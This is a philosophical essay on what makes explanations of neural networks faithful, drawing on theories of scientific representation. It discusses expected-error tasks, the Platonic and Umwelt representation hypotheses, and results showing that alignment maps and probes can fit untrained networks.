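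The force of the charge depends on what a perspectivist allows to vary. If only relevance varies, Chakravartty is right, but the result is harmless, because a realist can agree that people with different purposes need different facts. If accuracy varies too, it is hard to explain how a claim could be wrong from its own perspective. Ruyant considers full perspectivism the most coherent version but says it isn't realism.

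Interpretability researchers don't need to go that far. When someone copies C's reading into a westbound trip from D, the station network outputs C, whatever the experimenter's purpose. Researchers also have full access to the network, so they have less reason than physicists to accept the weaker thesis about unknowable facts. They still have to choose how to describe what they find, but tests on the network can show that a description is wrong.

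### Adequacy for purpose

Parker objected that Weisberg's formula didn't identify the similarities a purpose requires, and developed an alternative, the adequacy-for-purpose view. On this view, scientists should ask whether a model is good enough for a particular use, rather than how closely it resembles its target overall. The answer depends on the target, the user, how they use the model and the circumstances.

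Adequacy is therefore different from fidelity. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful, but it is inadequate for an engineer who has an hour to predict the effect of deleting a direction. An explanation can be adequate even when it gets a lot wrong. The six-entry table, for example, is adequate for someone who only wants the network's answers on ordinary trips.

The purpose can also change the role a feature plays. In Ruyant's example, scientists who only want to predict a quantity judge their model by whether it gives the right value. Scientists who want to explain the quantity won't consider a model unless it includes that value as an effect of some mechanism. Similarly, a correct answer on an ordinary trip is a success for an explanation meant to predict outputs, but only a precondition for one meant to describe how the network produces them.

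### Fidelity as low expected error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this dependence on purpose. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper's proposal is that researchers should treat an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network and test how well it answers a chosen set of questions. An interpretability task has three parts:

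- The query distribution μ is the set of questions that the explanation must answer about the network, with the weight each carries. A question can concern ordinary behaviour or the result of an intervention, such as "what would the network output if this activation were 2?"
- The class of admissible explanations 𝓔 contains the forms that an explanation may take, such as circuits or linear probes.
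- The measure of error D gives the size of the mistake when an explanation's answer differs from the network's.

Let q(N) be the correct answer to a question q about the network N on the inputs of interest, and let S_e(q) be the answer that the explanation e gives. The expected error of e is

L_μ(e) = 𝔼_{q∼μ}[D(q(N), S_e(q))]

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over questions drawn from μ. For a finite list, this average is the sum of each question's error multiplied by its weight. Fidelity means low expected error, and the best explanation in 𝓔 is the one with the lowest expected error. If even that explanation has a large error, 𝓔 doesn't contain a good one.

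Three established measures are special cases:

| Measure | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which property goes with these activations? | linear maps from activations to properties | classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | Does the output stay the same when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | parts of the wiring diagram | KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions |
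| IIA | What does the network output after this swap? | ways to align an algorithm with parts of the network | 0 if the prediction is right, 1 if it is wrong |

IIA weights every swap equally, so the expected error L is the share of swaps whose outcomes the algorithm predicts wrongly, and IIA = 1 − L. Probe accuracy also equals 1 − L if each wrong classification counts as an error of 1. For circuit faithfulness, an error of 0 means the circuit gives outputs the same probabilities as the full network does.

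A probe is tested only on activations that occur on ordinary inputs, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once researchers have fixed the task, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". Someone who thinks that the task is pointless can still do the calculation and should get the same number. (Several explanations may share the lowest error, so an objective answer need not be a unique one.)

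More depends on purpose in this view than in relevance perspectivism, because researchers choose D, which is a standard of accuracy. The result is still objective because they can write the standard down for others to apply. If a music magazine published its criteria in enough detail, its rivals could check whether its ranking followed them, even if they preferred other criteria.

### The station claim as a task

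The claim that the station network "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station" is right about every eastbound swap, but it wrongly predicts that altering the stored order will change westbound answers. Suppose that all the questions are about swaps between different trips in the same direction, and that a wrong prediction counts as 1. If p is the share of questions about westbound trips, its expected error is

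L = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

The error is 0 if all the questions are eastbound and 0.5 if half are westbound. The six-entry lookup table is wrong only on the eastbound questions, so its error is 1 − p. The corrected claim, that the stored order produces the eastbound answers and a table produces the westbound ones, has an error of 0 for every p. The table below adds questions about ordinary trips, which all three explanations answer correctly.

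| Questions | Original claim | Six-entry table | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastbound swaps only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half eastbound swaps, half westbound swaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half ordinary trips, a quarter eastbound swaps, a quarter westbound swaps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Fidelity also depends on how we measure error. Suppose we measure each error as the distance between the predicted station and the network's answer. Over the twelve swaps, the original claim's errors total 8 km, an average of about 0.67 km, and the lookup table's total 28 km, an average of about 2.33 km. The two explanations were tied before, but the table now does much worse because many of its mistakes involve D, which is far from the other stations. An engineer has a reason to prefer this measure if she worries about sending passengers a long way off course, but not if she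 only wants to know whether an answer is right.

The class of admissible explanations also matters. If it contains only the original claim and the lookup table, the lowest possible error on an even mix of swaps is 0.5. A researcher should then look for another kind of explanation instead of choosing between these two.

None of this determines which task is the right one. A researcher can choose the questions so that a favoured explanation scores best, just as a scientist can define relevance to make a theory true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and excludes some work from the framework, including exploratory research and studies of what people understand. The framework therefore covers only part of what Parker means by adequacy. Researchers can limit the admissible explanations to those simple enough for a person to follow, but the error formula doesn't measure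 whether a particular user succeeds with one.

### One picture of reality or many

The same questions arise about fidelity to the world, because a network's training task affects which features of the world it represents. The station network needs only the order of the stations to answer eastbound questions, while a network trained to predict travel times would also need the distances between them. Researchers disagree about whether such differences in representation will disappear as networks become more capable.

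*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, which networks increasingly recover.

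Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which items each one treats as similar. They measure the similarity of two items by their inner product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries in the two lists of activations and adding the results. For each item, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share that the two sets have in common. If k is 10 and the sets share four items, that item scores 0.4. The alignment of the networks is the average score over all items.

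One study compared 78 vision networks and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. It also compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that language networks that were better at predicting text were more closely aligned with the vision networks. A smaller study found that the similarities between colours were roughly the same when derived from images as from text, and that they resembled human perception.

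Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with the same similarities, whether they learn from images or text. Apart from a constant, the similarity of observations a and b is

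K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b, and P(a) is its probability in general. The similarity is high when two observations occur together more often than chance would predict. Real images and captions don't satisfy the assumption, since many different images fit the caption "a dog on a beach".

The alignment between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall is noise or a major difference. Even perfect alignment would not establish fidelity to the world. Two networks that stored the four stations as evenly spaced would be perfectly aligned and have the same error in the last gap.

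Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) explain the same similarities differently in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the part of the world that an organism can sense, understand and act on. They propose that what a system represents depends on its constraints, such as its senses, body, goals and resources. For a network, these include its architecture, training data and objective. Two systems should therefore have similar representations where their constraints overlap and different ones where they don't.

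Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between systems are often systematic and useful, and that the idea of a single best representation wrongly treats them as noise or incomplete learning. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and migratory birds detect the earth's magnetic field. People develop specialised brain regions through experience with reading or Pokémon. Many image-recognition networks rely on texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape.

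This evidence counts against the claim that all well-adapted systems represent the world in the same way, but Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They expect special-purpose systems to differ, and they accept that systems with different information can't converge completely. A bee has a small brain and a particular way of life, so its vision is weak evidence about whether very capable general-purpose networks would converge.

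Bosch and colleagues' stronger argument is that the networks' similarities may reflect a shared human environment rather than the structure of reality. Most of the networks researchers chose had learned from photographs people took or text people wrote, and performed tasks people care about. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry that researchers may prefer systems that resemble people.

Later measurements also suggest that the convergence is limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that, with the number of neighbours held fixed, alignment between vision and language networks falls as the dataset grows. The networks agree fairly well about broad categories but less well about the order of items within a category. More detailed captions improve agreement, but the gains level off before it matches the agreement between networks of the same kind.

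The answer depends partly on which features researchers compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for chance similarity. Agreement about close neighbours remained, but measures of the overall arrangement no longer showed convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of this kind changed the scale and the property being compared at the same time. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that reporting only the best-matching pair of layers hides where in the networks the agreement arises.

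These disagreements fit the distinction between relevance and accuracy. Two networks can share neighbourhoods without sharing distances. A researcher's purpose determines which of these properties matters, but not whether the networks share it. Bosch and colleagues go further and suggest judging a representation by its usefulness to the system rather than by its fit with an independent reality. The station network's even spacing is useful to the system but does not fit that reality, so neither standard can replace the other.

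Bosch and colleagues want researchers to compare networks that differ much more in their data, architectures and objectives, to find out whether shared representations come from the world or from shared human constraints. If capable networks trained on echolocation or smell still aligned with those trained on photographs, a shared human environment would be a much less plausible explanation.

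## Fidelity as the inferences a model licenses

On the inferential account, a model is valuable because people can reason from it to its target. A shipbuilder drags a scale model through a tank, measures the water's resistance and works out how powerful the real ship's engine must be. Philosophers call this surrogative inference. On similarity and structural accounts, a relation between model and target explains why this reasoning works. The inferential account instead holds that a model represents a target because people can justifiably reason from one to the other, and that no general matching relation is needed to explain why they can. Philosophers call this view deflationary because it leaves little for a theory of representation to explain.

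Suárez argued against similarity and isomorphism as theories of representation and proposed two conditions instead, which Nguyen and Frigg (2022) explain in *Scientific Representation*. First, the model must point to its target, which a user can arrange by stipulation. Second, competent, informed users must be able to draw specific conclusions about the target from the model. These conclusions can be false. Someone who reads Ptolemy's model correctly will infer that the planets circle the earth, so the model represents the solar system, but badly. A model's accuracy depends on how many of the conclusions are true, and users can give more weight to the important ones. By this measure, the researcher's original claim about the station network again scores 50 per cent, because six of its twelve conclusions about swaps are true.

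Critics think Suárez leaves out the most important part, an explanation of how people reason successfully from models. Gabriele Contessa complains that without one, their success is as mysterious as soothsaying. He proposes that users interpret a model by pairing each relevant object, property and relation in it with exactly one in the target. This explains where the conclusions come from, but Nguyen and Frigg point out that it excludes some successful models. A standard model of phase transitions, such as boiling, has infinitely many sites, which can't be paired one to one with the finite number of molecules in a pot of water.

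Suárez allows that similarity or isomorphism can explain particular cases but denies that any single relation explains them all. The claim about the stations gives true conclusions about eastbound trips because the network uses its stored order for those trips, and a defender of the mechanism account would say the same. Mechanisms therefore remain relevant on the inferential account. But Suárez says little about what entitles anyone to a conclusion. A person who guessed the corrected claim about the stations would draw twelve true conclusions without grounds for any of them.

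### Five entitlements

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, try to fill this gap. They define a scientific representation as a model from which people can draw scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. A conclusion is justified when the scientific community has secured five entitlements. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently:

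dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The equations alone describe two quantities that rise and fall in turn, or stay constant if x = γ/δ and y = α/β. To learn about animals from them, biologists have to interpret x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators. Then α is the growth rate of the prey, βxy is the rate at which predators eat them, δxy is the rate at which the predator population grows from eating them, and γ is the rate at which predators die or leave. The table applies the five entitlements to this model and to the claim about the stations.

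| Entitlement | Predators and prey | The station claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the conclusions answer the questions at hand | Can the two populations remain stable? | Which answers depend on the stored order? |
| Characterization: users have good reasons for their interpretation of the model's parts | x stands for the number of prey | the position variable stands for the reading along one direction |
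| Measurement: reliable measurements supply the values | fur-trade records of lynx and their prey | recorded readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Derivation: the result follows from the interpreted model | the populations are stable at γ/δ and α/β | a westbound trip from D with C's reading should give B |
| No defeaters: no fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the reasoning | no epidemic, for instance, has upset the balance | fails, because the network answers C |

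Characterization roughly corresponds to the assignment in Weisberg's construal. Measurement matters only when the answer depends on particular values, so biologists can conclude, without counting any animals, that a stable balance is possible.

The list is more useful than a score for finding what went wrong. The researcher's interpretation, measurements and derivation were all sound, and the westbound conclusion failed at the last step. But the last entitlement is ambiguous. Khalifa and his co-authors describe defeaters as facts and entitlements as statuses that a community achieves. A fact that refuted the claim existed before anyone ran the westbound swaps, but nobody knew about it. If unknown facts count as defeaters, no researcher can be sure of having secured the entitlement. If only known facts count, a justified conclusion can be false, so justification differs from fidelity. The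 second reading is closer to how scientists work.

Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, objects that the five entitlements tacitly rely on denotation, the relation between a symbol and what it stands for. The prey in the equations are an idealised population that grows without limit unless predators eat it, unlike any real fish. People must take the model to stand for the Adriatic fish before they can ask whether a result about this idealised population is relevant to the Adriatic. Khalifa and his co-authors reply that scientists make this connection in ordinary language, by calling x "the rabbit population", and that every theory of scientific representation takes ordinary language for granted.

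Sartori also argues that a model can represent a target without anyone endorsing the conclusions that follow from it. Ptolemy's model is again an example, since astronomers still regard it as a model of the solar system. This is a good reason not to define representation in terms of justified conclusions, but, as with similarity, it is a weaker objection to using the five entitlements as a standard for explanations of networks.

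### Do networks represent what scientists study with them?

Scientists also train networks to predict things such as the weather or the shapes of proteins. In these cases the network is the model and the world is the target, so the question is about fidelity to the world. In 2022, Florian Boge doubted that such networks could represent their targets, because he considered their internal structure too poor in concepts to support conclusions about particular aspects of the world.

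In *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?*, Sullivan argues that networks can represent things in the same way as highly idealised toy models. Scientists accept that toy models can represent things they barely resemble, provided that users know how to interpret them. Sullivan agrees that networks do badly by the standard of similarity. They often rely on loose correlations instead of causes, and engineers sometimes make the training data less like the world, as when they changed the colours of skin photographs for a network that detects melanoma.

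Part of the dispute is about the word "representation". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of it. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a pattern of activations is a representation because of what it does for the system, such as helping it complete a task. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a representation stands for a target, and its parts may correspond to parts of that target. The station network's readings are a functional representation on eastbound trips, but that doesn't show that their spacing corresponds to anything on the railway.

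Duede thinks that networks represent in the relational sense because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, such as a person's height in centimetres. He finds no good general reason to think that the layers in between do so in detail, and therefore classes networks as highly idealised models. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material. Researchers noticed that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show, since a layer can transform the previous one without representing some aspect of the material.

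His argument is strongest against claims about single neurons and against heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced an answer. It is weaker where researchers have found a particular direction and shown what it does by intervening on it. Even then, the intervention shows only what the direction does, and the relational claim still needs a comparison with the world.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, accepts Sullivan's emphasis on interpretation but argues that users of generic networks don't interpret them. A biologist can say what β stands for and reason about what would happen if it were larger. Nobody can say what most of a network's millions of parameters stand for, and users don't need to know, because they simply read off the prediction. Kieval reduces their reasoning to "M says that P; therefore, C". When a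 network forecasts rain and its users conclude that it will rain, P and C are the same.

Kieval says that, of the five entitlements, networks can have relevance, measurement and derivation but generally lack characterization. A philosopher can then deny that generic networks represent their targets, but this excludes some very successful scientific tools. The alternative is to count any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation, which makes representation almost trivial.

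Kieval's way out is what he calls indirect characterization. Engineers may not know what a network's parts mean, but they can use scientific knowledge to restrict what it is able to learn. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the structure of proteins, includes constraints that push its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality:

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

The direct distance between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third. Kieval argues that an architecture that fits the problem in this way gives scientists some reason to believe the trained network has picked up real structure.

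That reason can be limited, as the stations show. Evenly spaced stations satisfy the triangle inequality as well as the real ones do, so the constraint would rule out many impossible railways but not the network's mistake. Kieval claims only a defeasible reason, which is fair. But he also concludes that networks function as scientific representations only if engineers have built in such knowledge. His argument doesn't support that sharp line, because he also says that suitable constraints give a stronger reason and generic designs a weaker one, which is a difference of degree.

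### Are probes and patching aimed at the wrong target?

Kieval argues that interpretability methods such as probes and patching are "directed at the wrong target" for supplying the missing characterization, even though they can connect parts of a network with things in the world. They can show that a network uses information about something and that this information affects its predictions. That explains the network, but it doesn't necessarily give people a representation from which they can draw sound conclusions about the world.

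The distinction is correct. Suppose a researcher who has never seen the railway probes the network, finds readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and confirms by patching that they cause the eastbound answers. The researcher might correctly conclude that C lies east of B and wrongly conclude that the gaps are all equal. Both conclusions rest on an accurate description of the same direction, and further patching would not show which one is true.

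Still, calling the network the "wrong target" understates what the researcher has gained, and the network is the right target for someone who wants to know what it will do. Before the experiments, the researcher could only infer the next station from the predicted station. Afterwards, the researcher can say what one part of the network stands for and reason from that part, which is the kind of characterization that Kieval finds missing. The experiments can't justify the conclusion about the gaps, because a fact about the track defeats it.

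### What a reliable network can teach

Oh and Jin examine the most favorable conditions for learning about the world from a network, where the network predicts reliably and the explanation of it is faithful. They describe three situations, each harder to detect than the one before.

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on X-rays held back from training. Heat maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. To test this, the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation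 was faithful, but only knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from showed that a marker is not a sign of disease.

In the second situation, the misleading clue holds in every group of patients that anyone can test. For example, the way patients lie or stand for an X-ray might always correlate with the diagnosis. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions on all available data, so more testing of the same kind couldn't distinguish them. Researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward where staff position every patient the same way.

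In the third, the network is right about every possible case and uses no misleading clue, but it reaches its answers by steps unlike those in nature. Another network could give the same answers by steps that match nature's. Reliability and faithfulness could be perfect for both, so a scientist who trusts the matching network is right only by luck.

This argument shows that the two standards can't distinguish the networks, but reliability could still be evidence about structure. If networks that match a phenomenon's structure are more likely to be reliable than networks that don't, learning that a network is reliable makes a match more probable. How probable depends on base rates, as in the no-miracles argument. Oh and Jin could fairly answer that base rates have to come from a source other than the network and its explanation, and nobody has them for most phenomena that scientists study with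 networks.

A faithful description does identify something in the inputs that correlates with the outcome in the cases tested. For the X-rays, this was a fact about how hospitals had collected the images. A description can also suggest how a phenomenon might work, as how-possibly modelling does. To show how it actually works, scientists need independent theory, evidence from similar systems or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Building causal assumptions into the network doesn't remove this requirement, because the structure then comes from the engineers. Oh and Jin add that such assumptions may fix which steps occur and in what order without determining how the network carries out each step.

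### Useful falsehoods

Someone might defend a network's inaccuracies on the grounds that scientists routinely use false models. Oh and Jin report that philosophers who study idealisation disagree about what it is but agree that its value can't consist in accuracy. A deliberate falsehood can reveal something that a more accurate description would obscure with detail.

The predator and prey equations are a good example. In them, births happen continuously, all members of a species are alike, and prey die only when predators eat them. All of this is false of fish in the Adriatic. Now suppose that fishing removes a share f of both species in each period. The prey's growth rate falls to α − f and the predators' loss rate rises to γ + f, so the stable populations become

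x = (γ + f)/δ and y = (α − f)/β

With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.02, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.004, there are 100 prey and 30 predators without fishing. If f is 0.1, there are 125 prey and 25 predators. Fishing favours the prey, which explains why predatory fish became relatively more common when the First World War interrupted fishing. A simulation of every fish might have given more accurate numbers but made the reason less clear.

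The falsehoods are harmless here because of how scientists handle them. Khalifa and his co-authors say that an idealisation is acceptable if it doesn't distort the answers to the relevant questions or make them impossible to answer. Biologists know which assumptions are false, and they changed some to check that the result about fishing still held. They also draw a weaker conclusion than the equations give. As Sartori explains, they infer only that fishing makes the ratio of prey to predators more likely to rise, not that it must rise.

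None of this is possible without knowing which parts are false. Sartori notes that scientists have to recognise a property as idealised before they can justify it, and that it counts as idealised only by comparison with a target. Duede gives the example of a model that represents a flowing liquid as points moving on a grid. The model is useful for large-scale patterns of flow, but someone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what liquids are made of. Physicists avoid this mistake because they put the grid there themselves. The even spacing in the station network came from training, and someone without a map wouldn't know whether to rely on it.

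Sullivan is right that falsehood alone doesn't stop a network from representing its target. But the comparison between networks and toy models is weakest here, because users of a network don't have the list of falsehoods that users of a toy model usually have.

Explanations of networks can have the same problem. A researcher who leaves out the westbound lookup table on purpose knows what is missing and can warn readers. When an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, researchers know the size of the error but may not know which of their named directions are misleading. They can look for the misleading ones by changing activations and recording which predictions fail. To find out which parts of a network misrepresent a disease, a scientist also has to study patients.

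## Does a good match single out one explanation?

On the mechanism account, if an explanation of a network passes every test a researcher has run, it should be the only one that can. A realist wants to know which procedure the network uses, and two incompatible explanations can't both describe it. On a perspectival or inferential account, researchers can keep several explanations as long as each gives true answers to the questions they care about. Proofs and experiments now show that several explanations often pass the same tests, and that some explanations pass on networks that have learned nothing.

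### Newman's objection

The problem is older than neural networks. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the physical world but not what its objects and relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be very little knowledge, because saying only that some relation with a given structure holds among a group of objects tells us almost nothing about them except how many there are.

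If a relation is just a list of the pairs it holds between, then for any four objects, some relation arranges them in a line from first to last. For a coin, a key, a cup and a leaf, one such relation is (coin, key), (coin, cup), (coin, leaf), (key, cup), (key, leaf), (cup, leaf), which has the same structure as "before" among the four stations. Four objects have 24 possible orders, so 24 relations arrange them in a line. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists of pairs in all, and they include every structure that a single relation can give four objects.

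"The stations form a line from west to east" is a more informative claim, because it specifies a relation in advance and could have been false. Russell accepted the objection. Philosophers who still defend his view usually allow only certain relations, such as those that physically connect the objects, and must then justify the restriction.

Alignment maps give interpretability researchers a similar freedom. If researchers can choose any map after seeing the activations, the claim that a network implements an algorithm could be as empty as the claim about the coin and the key. Causal abstraction seems to prevent this, because the algorithm must also predict what happens when researchers change the activations.

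### A map for almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this protection fails if the map can be as complicated as researchers like. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- Someone could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
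- The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with which it correctly predicts the result of every activation swap.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each input produces different activations, so every layer contains full information about the input, however scrambled. The map can therefore put the value of the algorithm's variable in one slot and a record of everything else in another. A swap combines the variable's value from one input with the record from a different input, and the map must turn this combination back into activations for the network to finish its run. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map can turn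 the combination into those. In effect, the map contains a table of the right answers, so we can't learn from its success how the network finds them. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

The station network is a milder example of how much the result depends on the alignment map. The claim that it "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station" failed all six westbound swaps when the map covered only the direction that holds the readings. Suppose a second map treats the position as stored both in that direction and in the activations that supply the train's position to the lookup table, so that a swap changes both. When the researcher copies C's position into a westbound trip from D, the table looks up C and the network outputs B, as the claim predicts. The claim now passes all twelve tests, although the table doesn't use the order.

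Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find suitable maps. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps that rotate the activation space, and flexible nonlinear maps. On the same-or-different task with two pairs of objects, IIA with linear maps dropped sharply in the last layer of a small trained network, as if the relevant information had become harder to find there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer of that network, and it was above 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random parameters.

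For the other main task, they used four Pythia language networks. If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the network should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names recur and picks the first or second name accordingly. Only the two larger networks learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained networks of all four sizes.

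These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they did not find a good map in every case. For the task with pairs, another algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, which is about as good as guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small for it. When the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to train the map, they also found no good map for an untrained network with 410 million parameters, though the trained version still reached 100 per cent. Testing on new names is therefore a good way to expose a map that has memorised its answers, but more than one map could pass the test.

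### Every explanation of a small network

The theorem doesn't establish how many explanations a researcher would find in practice. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that researchers can check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The candidate explanations were combinations of logic gates such as AND and OR.

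They tried both of the usual strategies. In one, they listed the parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of the neurons in each part. In the other, they started with candidate algorithms and searched every group of neurons for places where swaps gave an IIA of 100 per cent. Both strategies found more than one explanation. Many different parts computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations. When they tested two candidate algorithms, the network matched both perfectly, each in more than one place.

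An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, a and b, and two pairs of neurons:

- The first pair computes max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1). The first value minus twice the second is XOR.
- The second pair computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is also XOR.

The network adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. If a researcher ablates either pair, the other still gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. One explanation is that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is that it checks whether a is 1 and b is 0, or b is 1 and a is 0. Both explanations pass the usual test for circuits, but they describe different steps in different neurons.

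A pluralist might reply that different explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by calling two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is still rather broad. Read literally, it applies to two researchers who disagree only about whether a neuron's high activation means "true" or "false", which is only a difference in notation. Two algorithms with different steps, as in the invented network, conflict more seriously.

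### A probe on an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that probes can also succeed on an untrained network. The researchers gave sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with its parameters set at random. They averaged its activations over each sentence and trained a simple probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probe did better than chance. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations tend to occur in positive reviews.

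A second experiment compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions, using 1,000 sentences. For each layer, the researchers calculated

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is the number of them on which the probe did at least as well as on the trained one. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. In every layer of the trained network, the probe beat guessing by a wide margin. But in no layer did it do significantly better than on the random networks, although its lead grew towards the later layers. When the probe had to predict parts of speech instead, the middle layers of the trained network did pass the test.

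The result doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment, but it shows that a probe doing much better than chance is weak evidence for this, because probes also do much better than chance on networks that can't have learned sentiment. Comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random networks corrects for this. The comparison wouldn't help with XOR, where the network has learned the task and several explanations fit.

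### What makes an answer unique

Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the available observations could, in principle, single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error on the chosen questions, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie for the lowest expected error, more data of the same kind can't make the task identifiable, because even perfect answers to the chosen questions would leave them tied.

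In the paper's very small example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. An explanation identifies the parts that produce the output, and researchers test it by setting all other parts to 0. The table also includes two interventions that make the network output 1 when X is 0.

| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
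|---|---|---|---|
| A does the work | right | right | wrong |
| B does the work | right | wrong | right |
| A and B both do | right | right | right |
| neither does | wrong when X is 1 | wrong | wrong |

On ordinary inputs, three explanations are perfect, so the task isn't identifiable. With the interventions, only one is left.

Researchers might hope to get a unique answer by asking fewer questions, but this can't work when a perfect explanation exists. An explanation that answers every question on a long list correctly also answers every question on a shorter one. If Z(μ) is the set of explanations that answer all the questions in μ correctly, and μ′ contains the same questions and more, then

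Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ)

If we remove questions from a test, every explanation that matched perfectly still does, and others may now match perfectly too. In the station network, if we drop the westbound swaps, the original claim scores as well as the corrected one, and if we drop all the swaps, the six-entry lookup table scores as well as both.

The argument has a gap when no admissible explanation is perfect. If the researcher allows only the original claim and the lookup table, the two tie on an even mix of swaps. Dropping the westbound swaps makes the original claim the unique best explanation, but the researcher has learned nothing new about the network. A unique best explanation means little unless its error is low on questions the researcher had good reason to ask. The paper recommends reporting the remaining error along with the explanation.

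### Simple maps

Most researchers already limit alignment maps to rotations or other linear maps, because they expect networks to store information along directions. Sutter and colleagues report an experiment that supports this restriction. They used two ways to compute the same logical function:

- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used. In the layer where they had built in the intermediate values, the right algorithm had an IIA of about 100 per cent with linear maps. The wrong one had an IIA of about 75 per cent on the first network and 65 per cent on the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks.

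So linear maps identified the right algorithm where flexible ones couldn't. But some information doesn't lie along a direction. Other researchers have found language networks that store the days of the week in a circle, for example. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss such a representation, but allowing any map lets them find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. Like the philosophers who answered Newman by limiting the allowed relations, researchers need an independent reason for the limit they choose.

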